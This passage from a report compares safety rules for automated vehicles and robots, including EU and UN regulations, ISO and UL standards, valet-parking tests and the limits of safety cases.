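For automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to select ordinary, critical and failure scenarios. Critical scenarios include edge cases, such as unexpected and exceptionally unlikely conditions, as well as heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras. The overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

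The regulation's technical annex also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Manufacturers must therefore rely partly on simulation and argument.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving. They require an audited safety management system, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Meeting reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) note that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

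The UN Regulation on vehicle approval, one of the two rules, can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. It will take effect only if no more than a fifth of the countries object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Even once in force, the regulation won't automatically allow driverless vehicles on public roads. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that countries can use it as a basis for their own approvals.

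The table compares the main standards and rules.

| Standard or rule | Rare and unknown situations | Stress tests | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Covered through the risk assessment | Requires measurements of stopping performance; permits stress tests of task software | Reliability of safety functions |
| ISO 13482 | Includes harm from wrong autonomous decisions | Permits them, depending on the risk assessment | Reliability of safety functions |
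| ISO 21448 | Known and unknown hazards without a fault | Requires a search for hazardous scenarios; the developer chooses the methods | The developer sets and justifies them |
| UL 4600 | The safety case must address both | Requires evidence of adequate testing, but no fixed set of tests | The developer sets and justifies them |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Critical and failure scenarios | Requires them | Suggests one death per 10 million hours |
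| UN Regulation (draft) | The safety case must address them | Requires several kinds of testing, with few fixed pass marks | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver |

### Prescribed tests and safety cases

Prescribed tests let an authority compare products and reject one that fails. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets such tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The car has to stop, then continue once they remove the object, so the test covers the restart, which is where the Cruise taxi and the forklift failed.

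But the manufacturer specifies the size of the smallest object the car must detect. If it chooses a dummy the size of a standing child, a car could pass without being tested with a crawling toddler-sized dummy. Developers can also tune a car to the published positions, much as manufacturers practise on NIST's courses. If testers ran each position only once, eight passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, even if all the positions were equally difficult.

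The authority has some protection against this because it sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios or test conditions. If it chooses some of these without telling the manufacturer in advance, the manufacturer has more reason to make the car safe throughout the car park, not only in the eight positions.

A safety case can cover hazards that no fixed list includes. Its author can explain why a humanoid should kneel instead of cutting its power, or why a robotaxi needs a different test after a software update. This flexibility is valuable while the technology changes quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind technical advances.

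The flexibility also makes safety cases hard to compare. The draft guidance summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it. The gap between Waymo's and IIHS's results for San Francisco suggests that how they apply it can matter a great deal.

A safety case also depends on how well people check it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its operators had a recently completed safety case, and an outside company had acted as independent adviser. The official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe.

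An assessor therefore needs enough technical knowledge to notice what is missing, access to the raw test results, and the authority to refuse approval. It is harder to keep assessors independent when the developer pays them, and people with the necessary skills are hard to find outside the companies that build the robots. Regulators can depend less on the assessor by requiring specific tests as well as a safety case, as the EU does for valet parking, where a car that hits the test dummy fails regardless of its safety case.
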